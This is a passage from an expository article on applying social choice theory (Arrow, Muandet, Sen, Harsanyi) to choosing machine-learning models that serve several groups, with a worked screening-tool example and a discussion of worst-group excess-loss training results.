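- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two models depends only on how each group ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no group whose strict preference between two models always prevails, whatever the other groups prefer.

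Arrow proved that with at least two groups and at least three models, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of models fails only the ordering condition.

A set of groups is decisive if the collective ranking places one model above another whenever every group in the set does, whatever the other groups prefer. By weak Pareto, A, B and C together are decisive. The main step of the proof shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set.

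Take three models f, g and h. Suppose that A prefers f to both of the others, while B and C prefer both f and h to g. All three groups prefer f to g, so f ranks above g. There are now two possibilities:

- f always ranks above h, however B and C rank those two. Then A decides between f and h alone.
- In at least one case, h ranks level with f or above it. Since f ranks above g, h then ranks above g too. This holds however A ranks g and h, so B and C decide between g and h without A.

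By independence, these results don't depend on how the groups rank the other models. A similar argument shows that a set of groups that decides one pair decides every pair. So either A is decisive, or B and C together are. In the second case, the same argument shows that B or C alone is decisive. Either way, a single group is decisive, which makes it a dictator.

### Muandet's theorem about learning algorithms

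Muandet (2022) applies this reasoning to machine learning in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*. The data come from n environments, which may be demographic groups, hospitals or individual phones. Each environment i has a risk function r_i that assigns a number to every hypothesis h (Muandet's term for a model), and the list r_1(h), …, r_n(h) is the loss vector of h. A learning algorithm is a choice rule that selects one or more hypotheses as the best from any set H of available hypotheses.

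Muandet first requires the algorithm to be internally consistent, which has two parts:

- An algorithm that selects h from a large set must also select h from any smaller set that contains it. If it picks a cubic from the polynomials of degree up to ten, it must pick the same cubic from those of degree up to five.
- An algorithm that selects both f and g from a small set, and still selects f from a larger one, must select g from the larger set too.

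An internally consistent algorithm behaves as if it ranked all the hypotheses and always chose the highest-ranked one. Any algorithm that minimises a single risk function is internally consistent.

Four more conditions concern the environments. Pareto Optimality applies the Pareto condition to pairs, so if f has lower risk than g in every environment, the algorithm must select only f from the two.

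Under Independence of Irrelevant Hypotheses, the selection from a set may depend only on how each environment ranks the hypotheses in that set. If C's loss under M1 rose from 9 to 900, C would still rank M1 last, so the selection from M1, M2 and M3 could not change.

The Invariance Restriction requires the selection to stay the same when a_i + b_i r_i replaces r_i, where b_i is positive and a_i and b_i can differ between environments. The equal-weight mean fails because it selects M1 on the original numbers, but multiplying C's losses by 10 gives M1, M2 and M3 totals of 93, 72 and 76, so it then selects M2. The minimax rule also fails. It selects M2 on the original numbers, but dividing C's losses by 10 reduces M1's largest loss to 2, so it then selects M1.

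Collective Intelligence requires that no single environment's strict preferences always determine the selection. This condition is weaker than its name suggests, since an algorithm that averaged the risks of A and B and ignored C would satisfy it.

Muandet's theorem states that for three or more environments, no internally consistent algorithm meets all four conditions. A corollary describes what remains without Collective Intelligence. For some fixed environment i, the algorithm selects

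{h in H : r_i(h) ≤ r_i(g) for every g in H}.

In other words, it minimises the risk of one environment and ignores the rest.

### How the two theorems compare

| Arrow | Muandet |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | No restriction on the risk functions |
| Ordering | Internal consistency |
| Weak Pareto | Pareto Optimality |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Independence of Irrelevant Hypotheses, Invariance Restriction |
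| Non-dictatorship | Collective Intelligence |

Muandet states the theorem for three or more environments, whereas Arrow's applies to two or more people. Muandet's proof also works for two environments, because a decisive set needs only two members to be split. The proof compares three hypotheses at a time, and the theorem fails with only two because a majority vote then meets every condition.

Muandet's independence condition makes the Invariance Restriction redundant. The condition already lets the algorithm use only the groups' rankings, and multiplying a group's losses by a positive number and adding a constant never changes its ranking. A developer who rejects the Invariance Restriction but keeps this form of independence still ends up with a dictator.

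The economist Amartya Sen used a weaker independence condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in terms of numbers. Two tables of losses must give the same collective ranking of two models if every group's losses for those two models are identical in both tables. Sums and means satisfy this condition. Sen showed that the impossibility returns if the ranking must also stay the same when each group's losses are rescaled separately, and Muandet's proof takes the same route. Rescaling can turn any two losses into any other two in the same order. For example, losses of 0.1 and 0.2 become 3 and 7 after multiplying by 40 and subtracting 1. The algorithm can therefore use only the order of each group's losses when it compares two models.

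The corollary also does not account for ties. An algorithm could minimise A's risk and use B's risk to break ties. It would satisfy every condition except Collective Intelligence, but it would not match Muandet's formula. The other groups can therefore have some influence, but only when the dictator is indifferent. Such ties are common if the risk is a count of errors in a small sample.

### What the theorem means for training

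Muandet calls the one surviving algorithm empirical risk minimisation and concludes that no rational algorithm can learn successfully across different environments. Both statements are easy to misread because, with several groups, empirical risk minimisation usually means pooling their data, which minimises the size-weighted sum of the group risks. That sum violates the Invariance Restriction, so the theorem rules out ordinary training as well as the alternatives to it. Muandet mentions experiments in which specialised methods for multiple domains did no better than empirical risk minimisation. The usual baseline in such experiments is training on pooled data, which the theorem also rules out, so they don't support the theorem.

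The theorem also sets no limit on how low the group risks can be. If one model is best for every group, an algorithm that minimises A's risk will find it, unless another model ties with it for A. A dictator is a problem only when the groups' rankings conflict. Data from B may help a developer estimate which model is best for A, but Muandet takes the risk functions as given and does not analyse generalisation to unseen data. A later version of the paper has the more cautious title *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence*.

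The theorem shows that rankings alone can't settle every possible conflict between groups while meeting the conditions. Muandet adds that this also holds for infinite sets of hypotheses, so more data or larger models would not be enough to avoid the problem.

A developer with three finished models might object that only one table of losses exists, so the rule's results on other tables don't matter. Ian Little made a similar objection to Arrow in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, the new collective ranking need not have any particular relation to the old one. The objection is weaker in machine learning, because developers usually choose a learning algorithm before they know the group risks, and then reuse it on new data.

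### Is separate rescaling reasonable?

Muandet motivates the Invariance Restriction by noting that applying a strictly increasing function to a single risk function doesn't change which hypothesis minimises it. But the analogy with several groups is poor. Multiplying every group's losses by the same positive number doesn't change which hypothesis has the lowest mean loss, whereas multiplying only C's losses changes how much they count relative to A's and B's. Requiring that this make no difference assumes from the start that the groups' losses can't be traded off.

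Suppose all the groups share the zero-one loss. A group risk of 0.1 then means 10 errors per 100 members in both A and C. Multiplying C's risks by 3 would mean that the tool makes three times as many errors on C. The Invariance Restriction treats this situation the same as the original one, which is unreasonable if the aim is to reduce errors.

Muandet's defence is that equal improvements in measured risk may not be equally good for the people affected. Muandet asks whether a new system for diagnosing COVID-19 would bring the same improvement to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore as to Siriraj Hospital in Thailand. A missed case could indeed be more dangerous in one hospital than in the other. But if it is, the hospitals don't share a loss function, and the error rate is only a rough substitute for the harm. Uncertainty about exactly how much worse an error is in one hospital is also a weak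 reason to ignore the sizes of improvements completely. If an error in one hospital is at most twice as bad as an error in the other, avoiding one error in the first isn't worth a hundred errors in the second.

The condition is far more reasonable when each group has its own loss function, inferred from its preferences. We can infer only the ratio of A's losses from its choices. If nothing else links A's unit to C's, a rule that depends on those units depends on an arbitrary decision by whoever wrote down the numbers.

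Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Welfarist Control Design*, which extends the theory to automatic systems that share out scarce resources such as power grid capacity. They recommend assuming separate scales when nobody can verify how one person's costs compare with another's, as with private discomfort from using less electricity. They consider a common unit plausible for identical rooftop solar systems on the same tariff. With separate scales and at least three outcomes, the only continuous cost functions that satisfy their Pareto and independence conditions are dictatorial.

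A justified common unit would make sums available again. Without one, the developer has to give up some other condition.

### Giving up the Pareto condition

This is the least attractive option because the rules it adds include a fixed ranking that ignores every group and a ranking that always reverses one group's preferences.

Some fairness measures still violate the condition. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome with costs (1, 2) to one with costs (3, 3). The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, ranks (3, 3) as better because the costs are equal, although both people are worse off. A developer who minimised only the gap between group risks would make the same mistake.

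Unanimous preferences deserve less respect when they rest on contradictory beliefs. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, groups might all favour a new model because each wrongly expects to be the one that benefits. This can't happen if their rankings come from accurately measured losses.

### Restricting the rankings

Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed on a line so that each group has a favourite model and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if rankings are single-peaked and the number of groups voting is odd, majority voting produces no cycles and the median group's favourite wins.

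The screening tool meets this condition if the candidate models use the same probabilities and differ only in their thresholds. If the probabilities are calibrated for every group, the threshold formula implies that each group gains as the threshold rises towards its best value and loses as the threshold rises past that value. The best thresholds for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so B's threshold would beat any other in a majority vote.

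This works because the candidates differ in only one respect. Models with different inputs or training data may not fit on a line. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked on any line. If they were, the middle model could not be any group's least favourite, but N1, N2 and N3 are each the least favourite of some group. Majority voting also ignores the strength of preferences, so the threshold of 0.5 would win even if A considered it disastrous.

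Muandet observes that machine learning already relies on restrictions of this general kind, such as the assumption that tasks are related or that some causal structure is the same in every environment. It is usually hard to test whether such restrictions hold. Some are also too weak to avoid the impossibility, which still holds, for example, if every group ranks lotteries over models by expected loss.

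### Accepting an incomplete ranking

A developer could rank one model above another only when every group agrees. M1, M2 and M3 then remain unranked, and the algorithm selects all three.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, defends incomplete rankings with an argument from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A person may find neither apple pie nor lemon sorbet tastier. If the two were equal, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it tastier than the sorbet, but often it doesn't. Chang concludes that the desserts are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and calls them "on a par".

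Models can be on a par in this sense too. Suppose a developer can't rank M1 and M2, and then improves M2 slightly, to losses of (5.9, 5.9, 5.9). The new model beats M2 but perhaps still doesn't beat M1. An algorithm that selects every unbeaten model would select both M1 and M2 from the original pair, but only M1 and the new model from all three. Dropping M2 while keeping M1 violates the second part of internal consistency, yet the selection seems sensible.

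With this algorithm, a developer can shortlist the unbeaten models in each family, then compare the shortlists, and get the same result as comparing all the models at once. Muandet's warning that choosing between families of models becomes extremely hard without internal consistency is therefore too strong here.

The more serious problem is that the developer still has to release one model. Goodman accepts this and argues that people have to commit to one conception of fairness before an AI system can apply it. An incomplete ranking therefore postpones the choice of an aggregator.

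In 1969, Allan Gibbard examined an intermediate option in which the collective ranking compares every pair of models but ties need not be transitive. If Arrow's other conditions hold, there is a set of groups whose shared preferences determine the collective ranking, and each group in the set can prevent the ranking from reversing its own preference between two models. When the set includes every group, any two models that groups rank in opposite orders are tied.

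### Dropping independence

Most familiar voting rules for three or more options violate independence. Under the Borda count, each group gives the most points to its favourite model and one point fewer for each step down. With three models, the points are 3, 2 and 1, and the totals are 7 for M1, 6 for M3 and 5 for M2.

Adding two poor models with losses (7, 7, 8) and (8, 8, 8.5), which are worse than M3 for every group, changes the winner from M1 to M3. With 5 points for first place, M3 gets 12, and M1 and M2 get 11 each. Whoever draws up the list of candidates can therefore influence the result by including models that nobody would release. Groups can also gain by misreporting their rankings, a complaint to which Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.

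*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that Arrow also assumed, without stating it, that the collective ranking of two options doesn't change when other options become unavailable. This assumption affects how to classify the Borda count, which violates independence if its points are based on a fixed list of all conceivable models. If the points are based only on the models on offer, the Borda count satisfies Muandet's independence condition but violates internal consistency.

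There are good reasons to give up independence. Peitler and Schlag repeat an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, while a fifth child would die under x and be cured under y. Four of the five children rank x above y. Their preferences over further options, including ones in which each of the four dies, would show how little the extra toy matters to them, but independence forbids using that information. *Individual and Social Welfare A Bayesian Perspective* (2022) calls the usual interpretation of Arrow's theorem unnecessary and unnatural, and adds that treating the theorem as a disturbing paradox led many economists to see social welfare research as a dead end.

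Peitler and Schlag weaken either independence or Arrow's unstated condition just enough to avoid the impossibility. In both versions, adding an option can affect the result only if someone ranks it above or below all the others. If the set of possible options is large enough, only one rule satisfies this requirement along with expected-utility axioms, a Pareto condition and equal treatment of individuals. The rule rescales each person's utility so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds up the results. One version takes the best and worst from the options on offer, and the other takes them from all possible options.

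For losses, the scale runs from 0 for a group's best model to 1 for its worst. The totals are then 1.00 for M1, 2.00 for M2 and 0.98 for M3, so M3 narrowly wins. Rescaling each group's losses separately doesn't change this result, but extending a group's range can change it. If the developer adds a model with losses (6, 6, 19), C's range grows from 3 to 13, the totals for M1 and M3 fall to 0.23 and 0.73, and M1 wins. Hall and colleagues object to this kind of rescaling because it allows such manipulation. Using all possible models to set the range would prevent it, but someone would then have to decide which models count as possible. The rule also gives every group's range the same importance, even if one group hardly cares which model it gets.

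Hall and colleagues prefer to let the ranking depend on one fixed benchmark that is worse for everybody than any of the options. The rule picks the option with the largest product of improvements over the benchmark, which is the solution John Nash proposed for bargaining problems. Suppose each group would have a loss of 10 without a screening tool. The products are 9 × 8 × 1 = 72 for M1, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for M2 and 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 for M3, so the rule picks M3. Multiplying C's losses by 10, including its benchmark, multiplies every product by 10 and leaves the ranking the same. Changing only the benchmark can change the choice. If C's loss without the tool were 30, the products would be 1,512, 384 and 1,127, and the rule would pick M1.

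### Replacing rankings with grades

Each group could instead grade every model on a scale such as good, acceptable or poor, and the developer could rank the models by their median grade. If the number of groups is odd and at least three, this method meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of voting. A median grade can still hide a very bad result for one group. If A and B graded M1 good and C graded it poor, its median grade would be good.

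Grades also have to mean roughly the same thing to everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people may use very different standards, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

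## Comparing the size of losses across groups

As with grades, adding up M1's losses of 1, 2 and 9 makes sense only if a unit of loss is the same amount of harm in every group. Other rules for combining losses need weaker or stronger assumptions. Welfare can be comparable between people to many different degrees, but Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had concentrated on the two extremes of full comparability and none.

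### Levels, differences and ratios

Sen described each possibility for what people can compare by the changes to the numbers that keep their information the same, such as converting a length from centimetres to inches. An acceptable rule must make the same choice before and after any such change. When people can compare less, more changes are allowed, so fewer rules are acceptable.

In the table, R_g is the risk of group g, each a is a positive number, each b can be any number, and each f is an increasing function. The last column combines results from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hall and colleagues, and Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). These results are for rules that also satisfy the Pareto and independence conditions, and some of them also assume continuity or equal treatment of the groups.

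| What people can compare | Changes that must not affect the choice | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's order of the models | R_g → f_g(R_g), with a separate f_g for each group | Dictatorship |
| Differences within each group | R_g → a_g R_g + b_g | Dictatorship |
| Levels across groups | R_g → f(R_g), with the same f for all | Minimax, given a further condition of equity |
| Differences across groups | R_g → aR_g + b_g | Weighted sums |
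| Levels and differences across groups | R_g → aR_g + b | The mean plus a term for the spread |
| Ratios across groups | R_g → aR_g | Also sums of powers of the losses |

Comparing differences in loss within each group doesn't help. Such a comparison might show, for example, that C gains one and a half times as much from replacing M1 with M2 as from replacing it with M3. But as Roberts points out, that statement involves three models, and independence allows the rule to consider only the two it is comparing.

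If only levels are comparable, people can agree that C under M1 is worse off than A under M2, but not by how much. Squaring every loss preserves all such comparisons, but it changes the sums for M1, M2 and M3 from 12, 18 and 13 to 86, 108 and 67, so M3 replaces M1 as the model with the smallest sum. The largest losses become 81, 36 and 49, and the minimax rule still selects M2. Squaring also doesn't affect the choice of a developer who looks only at the best-off group, or only at the median one. Hall and colleagues exclude these rules with an equity condition, under which a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes things worse if it affects nobody else and leaves the order of the two the same.

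If only differences in loss are comparable across groups, people can agree that replacing M1 with M2 raises A's loss by 5 and lowers C's by 3, but not on which group is worse off. Adding a constant to all of one group's losses must then leave the rule's choice unchanged. Subtracting 5 from all of C's losses keeps the sums in the same order, at 7, 13 and 8. But the largest losses become 4, 6 and 3, so the minimax choice changes from M2 to M3.

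With both kinds of comparison, a developer can mix the two rules. The point halfway between the mean and the largest loss is 6.5 for M1, 6.0 for M2 and 5.7 for M3, so this mixture selects M3. Roberts shows that the choice of rules is still limited. If a rule treats losses of (6, 6) and (7, 4) as equally good, it must also treat (8, 2) and (9, 0) as equal to (6, 6), because doubling and tripling every distance from 6 are permitted changes. The developer therefore can't require a larger reduction in one group's loss for each unit added to the other's as the gap between them grows.

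A developer may also think that a group with no preference between two models should have no influence on the choice between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that this condition, combined with equal treatment and a mild concern for the worse off, leaves only two kinds of rule. One is essentially the sum. The other is minimax with ties broken by the second-worst-off group, then the third, and so on.

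A rule that adds up squared losses needs a meaningful zero as well. On the original losses, it selects M3, with a total of 67. If 10 is added to every loss, the totals become 626 for M1, 768 for M2 and 627 for M3, so the rule selects M1. In Nebel's (2024) view, the strongest scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare is one where ratios between people are meaningful.

These assumptions can make a large practical difference. Hall and colleagues simulated a server that divides its transmission power among three people watching videos, using frame rate as a proxy for each viewer's benefit. A controller that treated gains in frame rate as comparable gave all the power to the viewers who could use it most efficiently. A controller that compared only levels of frame rate tried to make them equal, no matter how much power that wasted.

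### The problem of units

Group C's choices reveal only the ratio of its two losses, so tripling both doesn't change its preferences. But tripling them changes the summed losses for models M1, M2 and M3 to 30, 30 and 27, so the best model changes from M1 to M3. Multiplying C's losses by 10 instead makes M2 the best.

For a factor k, the sums are 3 + 9k for M1, 12 + 6k for M2 and 6 + 7k for M3. M1 has the smallest sum when k is below 1.5, M3 when it is between 1.5 and 6, and M2 when it is above 6. Muandet's invariance condition requires the same choice for every k, and no sum satisfies it.

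The developer doesn't need to know k exactly. If everybody agreed that a unit of C's loss was between two and five times as bad as a unit of A's or B's, M3 would have the smallest sum whatever the exact figure. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones for which nobody has the data. In the second case, a developer can try to estimate k. But a group that reports its own losses has a reason to exaggerate them, since a larger k moves the choice towards the model it prefers.

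A developer who doesn't know k could multiply the losses instead of adding them. The products are 18 for M1, 216 for M2 and 63 for M3. Coleman (2025) notes in *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* that rescaling one group's losses never changes the ranking by products, because it multiplies every product by the same number.

The product has a serious defect, because a model with losses (10, 10, 0) would have a product of 0 and beat all the others, although it is by far the worst for A and B. Coleman rejects an accuracy measure based on a geometric mean for this reason, since one perfect prediction brings the whole score to zero. By contrast, the product of improvements over a bad benchmark, which Nash proposed for bargaining, protects the group that gains least, because it falls to zero when one group gains nothing.

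### Money and other shared outcomes

A measurable stand-in for loss, such as money, could serve as a common unit across groups. Hall and colleagues work out when a stand-in gives the same ranking as the true losses. When the groups' losses are added together, the ranking is the same if the stand-in equals each group's true loss multiplied by a factor that all the groups share, plus a constant that may differ between them. If the possible losses are varied enough, no other kind of stand-in gives the same ranking.

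Money passes this test only if losing an extra krone is equally bad for everybody. Suppose that a unit of C's loss is three times as bad as a unit of A's or B's, but C's members are poorer and would pay only a third as much to avoid the same harm. A unit of loss then has the same price in all three groups, so a developer who adds up the prices picks M1 even though M3 is better on the true losses. Hall and colleagues list monetary costs among the cases where how one person's scale relates to another's may be unknown.

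The developer could compare the groups on another outcome that they all experience, such as missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies. A count of missed cancers is easier to check than a level of dread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes comparisons of private feelings as harder to justify than comparisons of objective goods, and suggests that measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do and be, may be less morally problematic.

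However, the screening tool makes two kinds of error. A, B and C may agree on how many cancers each model misses and how many false alarms it raises. Combining these counts into one loss requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, and the groups disagree about that. Imposing a single ratio would give the losses a common unit, but it would overrule at least two of the three groups. A shared outcome is a better, though partial, basis for comparison. For instance, if the groups accept that a missed cancer is equally bad for any patient, each can express the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of that harm.

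For the screening tool, this anchor would set the loss from a missed case at 1 for every group, and the loss from a false alarm at 1/9 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. Anchoring on false alarms instead would set the loss from a missed case at 9 for A, 1 for B and 1/4 for C. C's losses relative to A's would be 36 times as large under the first anchor as under the second. The choice of anchor can therefore decide which model is chosen, and the groups' preferences give no basis for picking one anchor over the other.

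### Scaling each group's range to 0–1

Peitler and Schlag's rule gives each group's best model a score of 0 and its worst a score of 1, so it doesn't require finding a shared outcome. Across the three models, A's losses run from 1 to 6, B's from 2 to 6 and C's from 6 to 9, so the rule divides them by 5, 4 and 3. A unit of C's loss therefore counts 5/3 as much as a unit of A's, only because C's losses happen to differ less across the available models.

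The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a moral doubt about treating people's best outcomes as equal. One person may be content with cheap food while another is satisfied only by caviar, and it isn't obviously fair to count them as equally well off when each has what they want. In the screening example, treating best outcomes as equal sets both C's best available loss of 6 and A's of 1 to 0.

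Scaling each group's losses to 0–1 is easier to defend as a way to give every group equal influence, as in a vote, than as a way to measure harm.

### Excess loss and minimax regret

Excess loss makes only half of this adjustment, because it subtracts each group's lowest available loss (1 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C) but does not change the unit.

| Model | Excess loss of A, B, C | Largest | After adding M4 | Largest |
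|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | (0, 0, 3) | 3 | (0, 0, 9) | 9 |
| M2 | (5, 4, 0) | 5 | (5, 4, 6) | **6** |
| M3 | (2, 1, 1) | **2** | (2, 1, 7) | 7 |
| M4 | – | – | (9, 8, 0) | 9 |

Minimax excess loss, also called minimax regret, selects M3. Under M3, each group's loss is at most 2 above the lowest it has under any of the models. Under M1, group C's loss is 3 above its lowest, and under M2, group A's loss is 5 above its lowest.

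In the right-hand columns, the developer adds a fourth model, M4, with losses (10, 10, 0). C's lowest available loss falls from 6 to 0, so its excess loss under each of the original models rises by 6. M2 now has the smallest maximum excess loss. Adding M4 breaks independence because it reverses the ranking of M2 and M3 without changing any group's loss under either model, even though M4 itself isn't chosen.

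Adding a constant to one group's losses doesn't affect its excess losses, so minimax excess loss requires only that differences in loss be comparable across groups. Roberts credits d'Aspremont and Gevers with proving in 1977 that weighted sums are the only rules that work with such limited information and also meet Arrow's other conditions. Any other rule that uses only this information, including minimax excess loss, must therefore violate at least one of those conditions.

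M4 could reasonably affect how the other models rank, because it shows that C's losses could have been avoided, which arguably gives C a stronger complaint against M3. But moving from M3 to M4 would raise the losses of A and B by 7 each, and C's complaint seems weak if the only remedy is a model that nobody would release. The developer can avoid the problem by fixing each group's reference in advance, for example at the lowest loss that a model built for that group alone could achieve. New candidates then don't affect the ranking of the old ones, although somebody still has to decide which models could have been built.

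Excess loss doesn't solve the problem of units either. If the developer multiplies C's losses by k, minimax excess loss selects M1 for k below 2/3, M3 for k between 2/3 and 5, and M2 for k above 5. If the developer minimises a sum instead, using excess loss doesn't change which model is selected, because it subtracts the same total from every model's sum. The excess losses add up to 3, 9 and 4, each 9 less than the original sum.

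### Training on worst-group excess loss

Machine-learning researchers have adopted excess loss because some groups are harder to predict than others, whichever model the developer uses. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) study patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had all the other's tests plus some more, the lowest achievable loss for the group with more tests is no higher than for the other group, provided that its models can ignore the extra tests. A high loss may therefore mean only that a group's records contain little useful information.

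Minimising the largest group loss can give a poor result when one group's outcomes are noisier than another's. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y as θx, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. In one hospital y always equals x, and in another y equals 3x plus noise with a variance of 9. The mean squared errors are (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)² + 9. The second is larger for any θ between 1 and 3, so minimising the worst loss gives θ = 3, with losses of 4 and 9. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss the model could achieve for that group, which is 0 for the first hospital and 9 for the second. Minimising the worst excess loss gives θ = 2, with losses of 1 and 10. Moving from θ = 2 to θ = 3 therefore raises the first hospital's loss by 3 and lowers the second's by only 1.

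*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for linear regression in general. If one group's noise is large enough, minimising the worst loss produces the best model for that group, regardless of the other groups. The model that minimises the worst excess loss does not depend on the noise, and it is never the best model for any one group unless all the groups have the same best model.

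The same pattern appeared in simulations with 100 training groups of 1,000 observations each and 10,000 new groups for testing. As the noise became more unequal, the worst excess loss rose substantially when minimising worst-group loss but stayed stable when minimising worst-group excess loss.

Their evidence from real patients is weaker. Mo and colleagues used records of 41,799 kidney transplants at 100 American centres to predict how long patients would go before their transplant failed or they died. They set aside 100 patients per centre for testing and repeated this 30 times. On the original data, all the methods had similar worst-case excess losses, with ordinary training on the pooled data doing slightly better. Larger differences appeared only after the researchers altered the data from one centre. When they added noise to its outcomes, minimising worst-group loss deteriorated fastest.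 When they changed how its outcomes depended on patients' characteristics, ordinary training deteriorated considerably. The experiment shows that using excess loss protects against unequal noise, but it does not show that noise differed enough between these centres to matter.

Konti and colleagues tested their method on three medical datasets:

- NHANES, a US health survey, with 17,005 adults and the task of predicting cardiovascular disease.
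- Fed-Heart, with 920 patients from four hospitals and the task of predicting heart disease.
- EMBED, with 128,680 breast-exam records and the task of classifying breast density.

One paper estimates each group's lowest achievable loss by training separate models on that group and testing them on patients left out of the training. On the two smaller datasets, it then subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It reports a worst-group loss up to 79% lower than that of competing methods, but those methods also differ in architecture. The table gives the worst-group excess loss from a separate comparison that keeps the architecture the same and changes only the quantity that training minimises.

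| Data | Minimising worst-group loss | Minimising worst-group excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, groups of 100 to 4,000 | 0.508 | **0.387** |
| Synthetic, groups of 30 to 20,000 | 0.672 | **0.653** |
| Synthetic, no shared tests, smallest group 100 | 0.270 | **0.124** |
| NHANES | 0.275 | **0.264** |
| Fed-Heart | **0.197** | 0.276 |
| EMBED | 0.177 | **0.165** |

The benefit is clearest in the synthetic data in the first row. The largest group had only very noisy tests, and its lowest achievable loss was 1.01, barely better than the 1.10 of a constant guess. The smallest group had informative tests and could have reached 0.15. Minimising worst-group loss focused on the large group, whose loss could hardly fall further, and left the small group with an excess loss of 0.51. In the second row, the group with the highest loss was also the furthest above its lowest achievable loss, so both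 methods helped the same patients.

The gains on NHANES and EMBED are small, and Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for them. A large gain on NHANES would have been surprising, because its groups' estimated lowest losses were close together, between 0.242 and 0.279.

On Fed-Heart, much depends on estimating those lowest losses well. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for uncertainty reduced its estimate from 0.238 to 0.076. If an estimate is too low, the group's excess loss looks larger than it is, and training gives the group too much weight. The reported excess losses use the same estimates, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Minimising excess loss gave a lower worst-group loss (0.558) than minimising worst-group loss directly (0.589), while the direct method gave the lower excess loss. With 920 patients in total, chance may explain much of this.

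Where the estimates are reliable, excess loss corrects for noise and missing information that no available model could overcome, but this correction doesn't help the affected patients. A group with poor tests can have an excess loss of zero and still receive many wrong diagnoses. The remedy may be to order better tests. If a hospital did, the group's lowest achievable loss would fall, so its excess loss would rise even if the existing model's predictions stayed the same.

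Excess loss also doesn't measure how much an error matters to the person who suffers it. Konti and colleagues use the same loss function for every group, as do Mo and colleagues, so both papers assume that losses are in the same units across groups. If a missed diagnosis is twice as harmful in one hospital because treatment there starts later, the original loss leaves out that factor of two, and subtracting the lowest achievable loss does not add it.

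## Weighted sums of losses and Harsanyi's theorem

A developer who adds up the groups' losses can correct for such a factor of two by doubling one hospital's weight. But there are other ways to combine losses, and most arguments for adding them assume a common unit. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 doesn't, and unlike his impartial observer argument, it doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Its premises are about how the groups and the collective choose between lotteries, and they imply that the collective must rank models by a weighted sum of the groups' losses. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who want one AI system to serve many people usually appeal to this theorem when they argue for combining preferences.

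### What the theorem assumes

A randomised model is a lottery that selects one of several models with stated probabilities. Harsanyi's assumptions, applied to models, are:

- Each group ranks randomised models by its expected loss.
- The collective ranks them by the expected value of a loss of its own, L.
- If every group is indifferent between two randomised models, so is the collective. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

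The theorem says that there are weights w_A, w_B and w_C and a constant b such that, for every model m,

L(m) = w_A R_A(m) + w_B R_B(m) + w_C R_C(m) + b.

The first two assumptions come from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which resembles Savage's but takes the probabilities as given. In this theory, each group's choices between lotteries determine its loss function, except for the function's unit and zero point.

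Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from, using two people who receive fruit. The same step works for two groups and four models with losses (0, 0), (a, 0), (0, b) and (a, b). A coin toss between (a, b) and (0, 0) gives A an even chance of losing a and B an even chance of losing b. A coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, b) gives them exactly the same chances. Both groups are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the collective must be too, which means that

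L(a, b) + L(0, 0) = L(a, 0) + L(0, b).

The collective loss from harming both groups is then the loss from harming A alone plus the loss from harming B alone. An egalitarian has reason to resist this step because, if a = b, the first toss always treats the groups alike, while the second always leaves one worse off.

Supporters of the minimax rule also have to reject one of the assumptions. Suppose three models have losses (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2, 2) for two groups. Each group is indifferent between the third model and a coin toss between the other two. If a developer applies minimax to whichever model the coin selects, the largest loss is 4 for the toss and 2 for the third model, so the developer prefers the third model, which violates Pareto indifference. Applying minimax to the groups' expected losses instead gives 2 in both cases. But the toss then ranks above both models it might select,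 which is impossible in a ranking by expected loss. Diamond's objection rests on this same preference for a coin toss.

### The proof

Suppose there are k models, and a randomised model picks one of them according to a list p of k probabilities. If R_g is the list of group g's losses under the k models, then the group's expected loss is R_g · p, the sum of each loss times its probability.

1. To compare two randomised models p and q, take the difference d = p − q. Its entries add up to zero, and group g is indifferent if R_g · d = 0.
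2. Every list d whose entries add up to zero represents such a comparison, apart from its size. To see this, add a small multiple of d to the lottery that gives every model the same chance. The result is another lottery.
3. Let **1** be a list of k ones, so that **1** · d is the sum of the entries of d. Pareto indifference then says that whenever **1** · d = 0 and R_g · d = 0 for every group, L · d = 0 too.
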